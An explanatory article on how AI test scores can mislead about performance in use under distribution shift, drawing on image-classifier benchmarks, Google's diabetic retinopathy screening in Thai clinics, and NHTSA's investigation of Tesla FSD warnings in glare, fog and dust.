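# Testing AI systems on the inputs they will meet in use

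## What a test score says about use in the field

Before an AI system goes into use, its developers usually score it on a test set, a collection of examples that people have gathered, cleared of unusable cases and labelled with the right answers. In use, the system receives deployment inputs, which are whatever its cameras, market feeds, patient records, documents and users supply. Any difference between the mix of cases in the test set and the mix in use is called distribution shift. Some shifts are harmless, but others cause a system with a good score to perform poorly in use, and developers can't tell from the score alone which to expect.

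A much-repeated example is a 2021 US Air Force test of an experimental program for recognising targets, which Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson described while he was assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, included in Air & Space Forces Magazine's (2021) December news round-up, reports that the program first worked on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. It then received data from another sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost straight above. Simpson put its accuracy on the new views at "maybe about 25 percent", while its confidence was about 90%. He blamed the training data the Air Force had supplied.

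Everything public about the test comes from those spoken remarks, so outsiders cannot tell how many images the testers used, how well the program had done on the oblique views, or how they arrived at the 90%. The angle, the sensor and the number of missiles all changed together, and any of them might account for the errors. Air Force Times also overstated the result in 2026, writing that the program had scored 25% "in real conditions" when Simpson had spoken of a test.

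### What the score estimates

A test score estimates a system's performance on the population from which the test examples came. Users want to know the error rate over every case that will ever come up. Nobody can measure that, so testers take a sample and calculate the fraction the system gets wrong. If the sample is drawn at random from the population, and the developers have not tuned the system to those examples, this fraction will be close to the true rate. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, point out that with 10,000 test images the 95% confidence interval extends at most about one percentage point either way.

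That interval concerns chance in the draw and nothing else. A million more oblique views would have settled the Air Force program's accuracy on oblique views almost exactly, and its accuracy from above would have stayed as uncertain as before. Recht and colleagues make the point with an identity. Take an old test set and a new one, each with its own population behind it. Then

old test error − new test error = (old test error − old population error) + (old population error − new population error) + (new population error − new test error).

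The first bracketed term is called the adaptivity gap, and it grows when developers choose among many versions of a system by looking at the same test set. The middle term is the distribution gap, the effect of moving from one population to another. The last is sampling error, the only one of the three that a larger new test set shrinks.

### Kinds of shift and where they come from

Statisticians sort distribution shifts by what has moved.

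- Covariate shift: the inputs change while the right answer for a given input stays the same. A speech recogniser that did well in quiet rooms goes into cars, where the same words arrive with engine noise.
- Label shift: the outcomes become more or less common while each outcome still looks the same. During an influenza epidemic more of the coughing patients have influenza, and its symptoms are what they were in summer.
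- Concept shift: the right answer for the same input changes. A tax law takes effect, and an expense that was deductible last year no longer is.

By Simpson's account, the Air Force program met a covariate shift, because the viewing angle changed but what counts as a missile did not. Concept shift can be deliberate. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) notes that spammers and fraudsters may change their behaviour to evade a detector.

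A shift in the data is a reason to check accuracy, but it doesn't prove that accuracy has fallen. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a paper on models for tabular data, includes experiments on income and on hospital readmission with benign shifts in the data. It argues that a monitor should raise an alarm only for shifts that damage predictions.

Testers also need to know how deployment inputs came to differ from test data, because the remedy depends on the cause. The difference can arise in four ways.

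- They are captured differently. Another sensor, angle, light, scanner or manner of writing stands between the world and the system.
- They are missing or late. The decision needs information that the system does not have when it decides, although the test record, which people completed afterwards, contains it.
- The test is contaminated by later knowledge. Information from after the decision has leaked into the test, as when a language model "forecasts" share prices for years that its training text already covers. Here the fault lies in the test, and the field is merely honest.
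- They are mixed in other proportions. The field holds the same kinds of case as the test set, with more of the hard ones or fewer of the ill ones.

These four differences do not exactly match the statisticians' three. For instance, a blood result that arrives too late changes the inputs and may also change the best available answer. But the four differences make it possible to compare eye clinics, cars, house purchases, trading desks, hospital wards and chatbots, which have little else in common.

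### The mix of conditions

The effect of proportions is a matter of arithmetic. Divide the inputs into conditions, such as clear and poor images. Let w be the share of inputs that falls under a condition and A the accuracy within it. Overall accuracy is then a weighted sum,

A = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + wₖAₖ,

in which the shares add up to 1. Suppose an invented model, X, is right on 95% of clear images and 60% of poor ones. When 5% of the images are poor, it scores 0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 60% = 93.25%. When 40% are poor, it scores 0.60 × 95% + 0.40 × 60% = 81%. The model is the same in both places. Now add a rival, Y, that is right on 91% of clear images and 80% of poor ones.

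| Share of poor images | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 93.25% | 90.45% |
| 40% | 81.0% | 86.6% |

A buyer who relies on the cleaner test set will pick X, but Y is the better choice wherever more than one image in six is poor. The buyer couldn't learn this from any single overall score.

Published accuracy figures often omit the share of test inputs that came from each condition. Air Force Times, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg reported in 2024, gives the Maven targeting platform an accuracy of roughly 60% at identifying objects, against 84% for human analysts, and below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. It does not give the share of images taken in those bad conditions. If that share was a quarter and accuracy on those images was 30%, accuracy in good conditions must have been 70%, and a month in which half the images were bad would lower the overall figure to 50%. The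 overall figure depends on the mix of conditions, so the 60% may not hold in another season or region.

The weighted sum is reliable only if two assumptions hold. Accuracy within each condition has to be the same in the field as in the test, which fails if "poor" images in the field are worse than the "poor" images in the test. The test set also has to contain every condition found in the field, because a condition with no test examples has no accuracy to put into the sum. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) describes training and test populations as mixtures of domains (hospitals, cameras, countries) with different weights, and similarly separates the case where only the weights change from the case where the domains are new. The near-vertical missile views seem to have been new. If only the weights have changed, a developer can estimate them from the system's own records and reweight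 the score.

Hospital data suggest that differences in the proportions of patient types account for a good part of some losses in performance. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) examines the performance gap that can appear when a prediction model moves from the hospitals that developed it to an outside one. The gap appeared at four of the outside hospitals, and at three of them it shrank or vanished when the comparison included only outside patients similar to the development patients. Prediction error also rose as patients became less similar, so the model may still perform poorly at a hospital where most patients are unlike those used to develop it.

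### Predictive value and prevalence

For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has a disease, a single accuracy figure runs two kinds of mistake together. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the system flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it correctly leaves alone. Neither answers the question of a doctor who has an alert on the screen, which is how likely it is that this patient is ill. That is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the disease, and it depends on prevalence, meaning how common the disease is among the people tested:

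predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)).

Take a system with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity and run it on 10,000 people.

| Prevalence | People with the disease | Correctly flagged | Flagged by mistake | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3,000 | 2,700 | 350 | about 89% |
| 5% | 500 | 450 | 475 | about 49% |

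This is only label shift, because the system handles each ill person and each healthy person exactly as before. Yet at 5% prevalence, more than half of its alerts are false. Overall accuracy rises from 93.5% to 94.75% because the great majority of people are now healthy, and the system classifies healthy people more accurately than ill people. A program that flagged nobody would score 95%. It is easy to be misled by the test score in this way, since ill patients are scarce and people who build test sets often collect extra ones.

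Researchers often report the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. Because the AUC compares one positive with one negative, it does not depend on prevalence. This makes it useful for comparing models across sites, but it can stay the same while a change in prevalence lowers the predictive value from 89% to 49%.

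A change in the images themselves can lower the AUC too. Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, trained two standard image classifiers on CheXpert, a public set of chest X-rays from Stanford, and tested them on MIMIC-CXR, a set from another hospital system. They looked at two findings, collapsed lung (pneumothorax) and fluid around the lung (pleural effusion). The AUC dropped by about 8 points in three of the four pairings of model and finding, and by 12.5 points in the fourth, from 0.935 to 0.810. The size of these drops is uncertain because the CheXpert scores come from only 202 images. For one model, the 95% interval for collapsed lung on CheXpert runs from 0.81 to 0.99, which includes its MIMIC-CXR score of 0.84.

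Zhang and colleagues' results on confidence come from more than 1,700 images and bear on what Simpson described. When the models were wrong on the new hospital's images, their average confidence was still between 0.70 and 0.83. The researchers then applied temperature scaling, a common correction that divides a model's raw outputs by a constant, chosen so that stated confidence matches actual accuracy on a set of known cases. They chose the constant on CheXpert, where both models had been too cautious, so the correction moved every output closer to certainty. At the new hospital, this raised average confidence in wrong answers in all four pairings, to between 0.74 and 0.86. A confidence figure therefore has the same limit as an accuracy figure, and correcting it on old data can make it worse on new data.

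### Whether the old score predicts the new one

A score that overstates accuracy in the field can still be useful for choosing between systems if the better system on the test is also the better one in use. Recht and colleagues checked this in 2019 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs on which image classifiers had competed for almost ten years. They repeated the original procedure as closely as they could, taking Flickr photographs uploaded in a similar period and paying online workers to pick out those that matched a class name. Accuracy on the new set, ImageNetV2, was 11 to 14 points lower, and the best model fell from 83% to 72%. However, the order of the models hardly changed, and each point gained on the old test came with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new one. If developers had merely been tuning to the old test images, the later models should have gained less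 on the new set.

Most of the drop in accuracy seems to have come from the mix of easy and hard photographs. Recht and colleagues recorded the share of workers who had selected each photograph, a rough measure of how easy it is to recognise. They then built three test sets from the same pool, all with correct labels, which differed only in how that share was used to choose photographs. Average accuracy on these sets ranged from 12 points below the original test to 2 points above it.

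Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later found a flaw in the version that was supposed to match the original. Only about ten workers had judged each photograph, so its measured share depended a good deal on luck. The Flickr pool held more hard photographs than ImageNet did, so a Flickr photograph with a high share was more likely to be a hard one that had scored high by chance. With 40 workers per photograph, the average share was 85% for the original images and 81% for the new ones, which meant the new test set was harder despite the care taken to match the original. After correcting for the flaw, they estimated that only 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

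WILDS, a collection assembled by Koh and colleagues, contains ten datasets with shifts between training and test data that arise in real applications. A model for finding tumours in tissue slides was 93.2% accurate on slides from the hospitals that supplied its training data and 70.3% accurate on slides from a new hospital. A classifier of toxic online comments was 92.2% accurate on average and 56.0% accurate for the group on which it did worst. These gaps are not typical of shifts in general, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets on which performance dropped and left out others on which it did not, including one on recognising objects from cars in different places. They also warn that accuracy can drop because the new test images are harder. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, for example, and dense wheat is harder to pick out, so a detector might do worse there even if it had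 trained on local fields. Isolating the effect of the shift requires keeping the test images fixed and changing the training data. When they did this for wheat, a gap of 13.7 points remained.

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested again whether models rank in the same order on new data as on old, using several WILDS datasets among others. Across many models and shifts, accuracy on the old data was strongly correlated with accuracy on the new, a pattern now known as "accuracy on the line". The correlation was weaker for the tumour slides and for some artificial image corruptions.

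Later work has found more exceptions. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, report real datasets on which models that scored better on the old data tended to score worse on the new data. *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023) reports that, for models above 70% on ImageNet, further gains there had almost no relation to performance on wildlife camera photographs (a correlation of 0.17). Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy labels combined with irrelevant input features can make the correlation negative. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) examines data pooled from several sources, where the link between source and label changes after training. The size of that change was a good predictor of accuracy for the worst-served group on the new data, but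 worst-group accuracy on the old data was a poor one.

A model that scores well in testing but fails in use has most likely learned a shortcut, a feature that goes with the right answer in the old data but may not elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of X-rays of collapsed lungs, where many of the patients already had a chest tube, the treatment for the condition. A model that looks for the tube scores well on these images but misses patients who haven't been treated yet. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most popular collections of shifted data don't test for this kind of shortcut. If they are right, the linear relationship between accuracy on old and shifted data is due in large part to the choice of datasets, and a developer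 who finds it on a public benchmark has learned little about how a model will perform in a hospital where the shortcut fails.

Averaging can hide the same problem within a single dataset. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched widely used datasets for groups of examples on which models that scored higher on the old data did worse. Some of these groups made up more than half of the new data. One of the researchers, Marzyeh Ghassemi, says in MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* that the best model on average could be the worst for 6 to 75% of the new data. Because the researchers were searching for failures, these percentages show how bad results can be despite a good average, not what a typical patient should expect. The chest X-ray models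 with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged central chest cavity, but a hospital that looked only at overall performance would have chosen them.

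## Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes does to the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It can cause blindness, but early treatment can prevent this, so health services try to photograph the retinas of people with diabetes at regular intervals. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 1,500 eye doctors, half of whom work in Bangkok. Its national screening programme began in 2013 and by 2019 had never reached half of the country's diabetic patients in a single year. Google has developed software that grades the photographs. Researchers have tested it on stored photographs, watched nurses use it and run a trial on patients. Together, these studies show how far its score on stored photographs predicts its performance in a clinic.

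### Scores on stored photographs

Gulshan, Peng and colleagues describe the first version in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* (2016). They trained a neural network on 128,175 photographs from three Indian eye hospitals and from EyePACS, a US screening service. A panel of 54 eye doctors and senior trainees had graded each photograph three to seven times. The network learned to recognise referable disease, which means moderate or worse retinopathy, swelling near the centre of the retina (macular oedema), or both. It also learned to predict whether a photograph was clear enough to grade.

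The network gives each photograph a score between 0 and 1, and the researchers chose the score above which a patient should see a specialist. A low cut-off catches more disease but causes more false alarms, which is usually the right choice in screening. Sensitivity at the low cut-off was above 96% on both of their test sets. On the US photographs, a higher cut-off reduced sensitivity to 90.3% and raised specificity to 98.1%.

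In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019) tested a newer version on stored photographs from all 13 of Thailand's health regions. Their target was retinopathy of at least moderate severity, and they scored macular oedema separately.

| Source of photographs | Photographs scored | Share left out as ungradable | Sensitivity | Specificity |
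|---|---|---|---|---|
| US screening sites, 2015 | 8,788 | 12% | 97.5% | 93.4% |
| French hospitals, 2005–2010 | 1,745 | 0.2% | 96.1% | 93.9% |
| Thai national programme | 25,326 | 15% | 96.8% | 95.6% |

The Thai result was a success for the software. The photographs came from a country that had supplied none of the 2016 training data, and they were taken with a wide range of equipment. *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras* reports camera resolutions from 2 to 18 megapixels in the same programme. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues also compared the software with 13 of the programme's human graders, one from each region. The graders reached a sensitivity of 73.4% and a specificity of 98.0%. Of 602 photographs that showed severe or worse retinopathy, the software would have failed to refer 20 and the graders 73.

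The software's 96.8% sensitivity is probably an overestimate, though. Retina specialists decided the right answer when the software and the grader disagreed about referable disease, but when the two agreed, the researchers mostly accepted their shared grade, so cases that both had missed were counted as healthy. The specialists checked 5% of the photographs on which the two agreed, and each missed case they found represents about twenty in the full set. From this sample, the researchers estimated sensitivity at 86.2% for the software and 61.1% for the graders. The software would then miss about 14% of referable disease, rather than 3%.

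The researchers also left out 4,595 images that the software, the grader or both had rejected as too poor to judge. They excluded patients with certain other retinal diseases, and warned that the exclusions may have inflated the software's performance. They had expected poor images to be common, and allowed for 20% when they calculated how many patients to include.

### Eleven clinics

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes what happened when nurses used the software on patients. Over eight months, the team visited 11 clinics in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai, where they observed and interviewed nurses (Beede, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, 2020). A separate, concurrent study measured accuracy.

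Before the software arrived, a nurse photographed the patient's eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere. If the pictures looked normal, the nurse usually emailed them in batches covering several weeks, and the answers came back one or two weeks later. Some nurses sent abnormal-looking pictures by instant message and waited days for an answer. Most nurses felt they could notice retinopathy but not judge its severity. "I know if it's not normal, but I don't know what to call it," one of them told Beede and colleagues. Software that could return a grade within ten minutes promised to help these nurses and their patients a great deal.

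MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports that Google's software rejected more than a fifth of the photographs, returning no grade. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and some pictures came out blurred or with dark areas. Undilated pupils probably made the problem worse. *Longitudinal Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in a Nationwide Screening Program* explains that the Thai programme photographs patients without the drops that widen the pupil, whereas staff had dilated the pupils for 40% or more of the photographs in each of the two 2016 test sets. *Diagnostic test accuracy of diabetic retinopathy screening by physician graders*, which used a hand-held camera, found that the share of patients with at least one ungradable eye fell from 31.0% to 11.4% after dilation.

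The software rejected poor photographs because its developers had set a quality threshold, preferring no result to an unreliable one. MIT Technology Review attributes the rejections to training on high-quality scans, but that can be only part of the explanation, at least for the first version, because a quarter of the 2016 development photographs that the panel checked for quality were not fully gradable.

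Slow internet connections were another problem because the software ran on remote servers. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that each photograph took 60 to 90 seconds to upload. One nurse said that her clinic had managed only ten patients in the first two hours of a morning, with people waiting since six. Uploading two photographs per patient at that speed would take 20 to 30 minutes in total, so outages or repeat photographs may have taken up much of the remaining time. A test on stored photographs can't reveal these delays because the files have already been uploaded.

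The clinics told patients with rejected photographs to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. This was hard on people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses spent time retaking or editing the pictures, and were annoyed at having to send away patients whose eyes they believed to be healthy. The software may often have been right about whether a picture could be graded. In the 2019 study, specialists reviewed a sample of photographs that only the software or only the human grader had called ungradable, and they agreed with the software 71% of the time. But a patient whose photograph is too poor to grade does not necessarily need to travel to a specialist. Beede's team therefore changed the procedure during the study so that an eye specialist reviewed each ungradable photograph together with the patient's medical records before deciding on a referral.

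The software helped when the photographs were good and the internet connection worked. Nurses could then identify a positive case on the spot and refer the patient sooner. Beede told MIT Technology Review that one nurse had screened 1,000 patients on her own and was "unstoppable" with the new tool.

### What a quality gate does to the score

A quality gate is a rule that rejects inputs below some standard. Gates are useful in medicine because a patient with retinopathy may wait a year or more for the next screening if the software labels a dark photograph "healthy". When the software rejects the photograph instead, the patient and clinic staff at least know that the eye still needs to be assessed.

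The gate also changes what the accuracy figures measure. Researchers calculate sensitivity and specificity only over the photographs that pass, which excludes the poor photographs that software is most likely to misread. The gate removes the "poor" condition from the weighted sum in the previous section and divides its weight among the other conditions. The resulting figure is correct for the remaining photographs, but it leaves out every patient who went home without a result.

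For a screening programme, the more useful quantity is the share of all ill patients whom the software correctly flags:

share flagged = (share of ill patients whose photographs pass) × (sensitivity on photographs that pass).

A stricter image-quality check usually raises sensitivity on the photographs the system accepts but lowers the share it accepts. If a report gives only the sensitivity, a system with a stricter check looks better. Two systems with equal sensitivity may serve a clinic very differently, so to compare them a buyer also needs their rejection rates, measured on that clinic's own photographs.

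### The trial at nine sites

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial at nine primary care sites in the Thai programme between December 2018 and March 2020. This was probably the accuracy study that Beede's team worked alongside. The software graded photographs and recommended referrals in real time, and a regional retina specialist also read every photograph as a safety measure. A separate panel of retina specialists supplied the right answers. The researchers excluded people with previously diagnosed advanced retinopathy or macular oedema, past laser treatment or surgery on the retina, other eye diseases that called for a referral, or eyes that the staff could not photograph. They included 7,651 of the 7,940 patients they considered in the analysis.

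The main target was vision-threatening disease, meaning either retinopathy that was severe or worse, or macular oedema. The software's sensitivity was 91.4% and its specificity 95.4%. The regional specialists had nearly the same specificity, 95.5%, but a lower sensitivity, 84.8%. The 91.4% isn't directly comparable with the 96.8% from the stored Thai photographs, which also covered milder disease and was measured against a weaker standard of correctness. Still, the trial is good evidence that the software remained accurate in clinics. Engadget's headline about an AI that "fell short in real-life tests" fairly describes the rejections and the delays, but it would be wrong to conclude that the software misread the photographs it accepted.

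Clinic staff took the photographs in their own rooms with their own equipment, so the trial could measure how well the software handled the pictures they took. The total of 2,412 patients referred (31.5%) combines referrals for retinopathy, macular oedema, ungradable photographs and poor eyesight, so it does not show how many people had to travel because of a bad picture. A 2026 review in Retinal Physician reports that 8% to 39% of images in this trial were rejected because of quality thresholds, but it does not explain what the range covers. If it is a range across sites, a patient's chance of getting a result depended heavily on which clinic took the picture.

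The trial had no comparison group that went without the software, so it can't show whether more patients reached treatment. Yuan and Lee (2022) write in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, a commentary published with the trial, that the researchers implied but did not prove that immediate results make patients more likely to attend a referral, or that the software frees human graders for other work. They add that nobody had validated a solution to the slow connections and camera trouble. The trial also had a retina specialist read every photograph, which a programme that bought the software to save labour would not do.

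### Two ways to count an ungradable photograph

A hypothetical clinic screens 1,000 people, 100 of whom have referable disease. The photographs of 200 patients are ungradable, and 20 of these patients have the disease, the same rate as among everyone else. The software has a sensitivity and a specificity of 95% on the other 800. The clinic can leave the 200 out of the score or count each of them as a referral, as the Thai clinics did at first.

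| | Ungradable left out | Ungradable counted as referrals |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients referred | 76 of 80 | 96 of 100 |
| Sensitivity | 95% | 96% |
| Healthy patients referred | 36 of 720 | 216 of 900 |
| Specificity | 95% | 76% |
| Total referrals | 112 | 312 |
| Share of referred patients who are ill | 68% | 31% |

Sensitivity goes up slightly, because referral is the right outcome for an ill patient even when the software couldn't read the image. Specificity drops by 19 points, and specialists get almost three times as many patients. A hospital that used the left-hand column to plan specialist appointments would schedule far too few.

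The 96% also depends on everyone keeping the appointment. If half of the 200 people with ungradable photographs stay away, 10 ill patients go unseen, on top of the 4 the software missed, and only 86 of the 100 reach a specialist. The change that Beede's team made would help. If a specialist could safely rule out a referral for half of the 180 healthy people in this group, total referrals would fall from 312 to 222 and specificity would recover to 86%.

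Two studies give some idea of how many people with ungradable photographs are really ill. *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema*, a study of screening among American Indians and Alaska Natives, includes records for 799 such patients who had a full eye examination within a year. The records showed moderate retinopathy in 2.5%, severe in 0.6%, the most advanced form in 2.6% and macular oedema in 2.9%. A further 24.0% had retinopathy of unstated severity. The researchers concluded that sight-threatening disease was not much more common in this group than among other patients. *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* followed 3,567 people whose first photographs were ungradable. At the next screening, 61.6% had no retinopathy, 10.0% had some, and 28.4% had ungradable photographs again. The 10% in the example is therefore plausible, but the true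 figure is uncertain because so many people in both studies never got a clear result.

Some of the 180 "healthy" referrals would also be worth making. A cataract, which clouds the lens, often makes the photograph ungradable, and the patient needs an eye clinic with or without retinopathy. *Impact of targeted diabetic retinopathy training for graders in Vietnam* gives this as a reason to include ungradable images in accuracy figures, particularly in poorer countries, where cataract is common. The right-hand column still counts such a patient as a false alarm for retinopathy.

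### Results since 2024

Poor photographs have also been a problem for AI eye screening in the United States. Researchers at Temple University in Philadelphia compared screening in nine primary care practices and two eye clinics, and presented the results at a conference in 2024. In primary care, 42.5% of the photographs were ungradable, compared with 14.5% in the eye clinics, according to MDedge's *Study of AI for Retina Disease Finds Many Unusable Images*. Some showed an eyelid or the curtains on the wall. All the camera operators had been trained, but the primary care practices used medical assistants, while the eye clinics had a specialised photographer. The study leader, Madelyn Class, suggested that some of the assistants were rushed or out of practice. The two groups of patients also differed, so the gap may not be entirely due to the operators. Follow-up was worse in primary care too,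 where 58% of patients had a further appointment, compared with 80% in the eye clinics.

Results from England are much better. The review in Retinal Physician describes a 2025 comparison of eight commercial systems on 201,438 routine screening visits in London. For the most advanced retinopathy, sensitivity ranged from 95.8% to 99.5%, while the human graders who normally do the first reading caught 96.4%. Results varied little with age, sex or ethnicity. Conditions in the English programme are more favourable to the software than those in the Thai clinics. Staff dilate the pupils and take two views of each eye, and up to three trained people grade the photographs under a common system of quality checks. In the arrangement the English studies evaluated, a human grader also reads every photograph the software marks as positive, so a false alarm takes a few minutes of a grader's time rather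 than a day of the patient's.

Even there, the choice of system matters a great deal. The systems wrongly marked between 4.3% and 61.4% of people without retinopathy as positive. The best system would remove 77% of visits from the human graders' queue and the worst 26%. The same review cites an earlier test of seven systems on photographs of 23,724 US veterans, in which sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%. Regulators had approved several products of this kind by then, and a buyer who relied on approval alone could have chosen a system at either end of those ranges.

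One of the benefits that Yuan and Lee called unproven also has better evidence now. In a randomised trial among young people with diabetes, which Retinal Physician summarises, everyone offered AI screening during a clinic visit completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those who received an ordinary referral. It doesn't follow that Thai patients with rejected photographs would do as well, since they too received an ordinary referral.

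Developers in India have addressed the connection problem with software that works offline. Ophthalmology Times' *Offline smartphone AI accurately detects DR, glaucoma, and AMD* describes a prospective study in Pune of software that runs entirely on a smartphone-based camera, and reports high diagnostic accuracy. No upload is needed, but the operator still has to take a clear picture. Another Indian study, *Validation of a Deep Learning Model for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2025), enrolled patients at a clinic for young people with diabetes. Young retinas often have a sheen that software can mistake for signs of disease. Earlier test sets would rarely have included it, because the average patient in them was in their fifties or older.

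Google's system has grown from a research project into a service. Hassidim and Chou (2026), in *Google Research at The Check Up*, say that Google and its partners in India, Thailand and Australia have provided more than a million screenings, with a diagnosis in as little as two minutes. This is strong evidence that clinics can fit the software into their work, but the announcement doesn't report accuracy or a rejection rate. Brant, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, set out to measure performance after deployment, using a sample of roughly 1% of photographs from the service at Aravind Eye Hospital. Such a sample can be used to estimate both sensitivity and the rejection rate in clinics today if it includes the rejected photographs.

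## Driver assistance in glare, fog and dust

A car whose cameras lose sight of the road at motorway speed has a few seconds to hand control to its driver, whereas a patient whose photograph was too dark for Google's retinal software had to come back another day. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, relies on cameras alone to steer, brake and accelerate, and the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. As part of its move away from radar, which began in mid-2021, Tesla introduced a degradation detection system, software meant to recognise when the cameras can't see well enough and warn the driver. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been investigating FSD's performance in poor visibility since 2024, and the investigation now centres on those warnings.

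### Nine crashes

On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of an estimated 2.4 million Teslas after four crashes. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2024) reports that the cars that crashed had entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged, and that one of them struck and killed a pedestrian.

On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis and extended it to 3,203,754 vehicles. By then it had nine incidents, still including only one death, and planned to examine six more recent ones. According to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), in the crashes it had reviewed the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes, and in each of these FSD had also lost track of a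 vehicle ahead or never detected it.

The definition of the alleged defect has narrowed. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) defined it as a failure to detect or respond properly to reduced visibility, which could include bad driving in fog. Since March 2026, it has been defined as the degradation detection system's failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver.

Tesla reported the fatal crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened, and started work on an update to that system the next day. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine incidents if the cars had had it. In March 2026 NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which vehicles had received it.

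The nine crashes cannot show how often the warnings fail, because nobody outside Tesla knows how many times drivers using FSD in glare or dust got a timely alert. The count is probably also too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. NHTSA also opened a separate audit, with *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), into numerous Tesla crash reports that arrived several months or more after the crash.

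NHTSA can open an investigation without having found a defect. Just Auto reports that the agency must carry out an engineering analysis before it can pursue a recall. It may seek one if it believes that the vehicles pose an unreasonable risk to safety, according to Fox Business' *Feds investigating the safety of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' feature*.

### The test data NHTSA wants

On 2 July 2026 the agency sent Tesla 24 numbered requests. The request most useful for judging the monitor concerns two updates called "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". For each update, NHTSA asks for the size of the training, validation and test sets and how many examples in each represent conditions such as fog, glare and airborne dust (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). It also asks for the counts of correct alerts, false alerts, correct silences and missed cases, the cut-off that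 triggers the failsafe, and ten randomly selected training examples of each condition that triggers it.

NHTSA could calculate sensitivity and specificity from the four counts. The number of foggy or dusty examples matters just as much, because a good overall score is almost no evidence of how well the system works in dust if only a few dozen frames in a million contain it.

Tesla must also tell NHTSA how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view, how long until an alert follows, and how long the driver then has before FSD disengages. It must give the greatest distance at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and list the conditions that the system cannot recognise. In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, and NHTSA wants the reasons and any studies of the effect on drivers. NHTSA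 has also asked for everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras. The document isn't public, and its title alone is weak evidence of what Tesla understood.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight requests, including the one on "Radar Saves Us", but kept the August deadline for the monitor's test data. By early October there seemed to be no public version of the answers and no recall in this case.

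Outsiders may never see most of the figures. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of an earlier submission secret "in perpetuity", arguing that competitors could use them to improve their own technology. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that a later reply was entirely confidential.

### Tesla's position

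Tesla states in its owner's manuals and in briefings to NHTSA that FSD needs human supervision, according to Krisher's Associated Press report, *US agency says Tesla’s public statements imply that its vehicles can drive themselves*. That would make the driver responsible in poor visibility, whether or not the system alerts them. NHTSA objects that Tesla's publicity implies the cars can drive themselves, and in May 2024 it asked the company to "revisit its communications". In its 2026 letter, NHTSA listed 15 public examples for Tesla to confirm or correct. In one, Elon Musk wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post about its trouble with fog, rain and direct sunlight.

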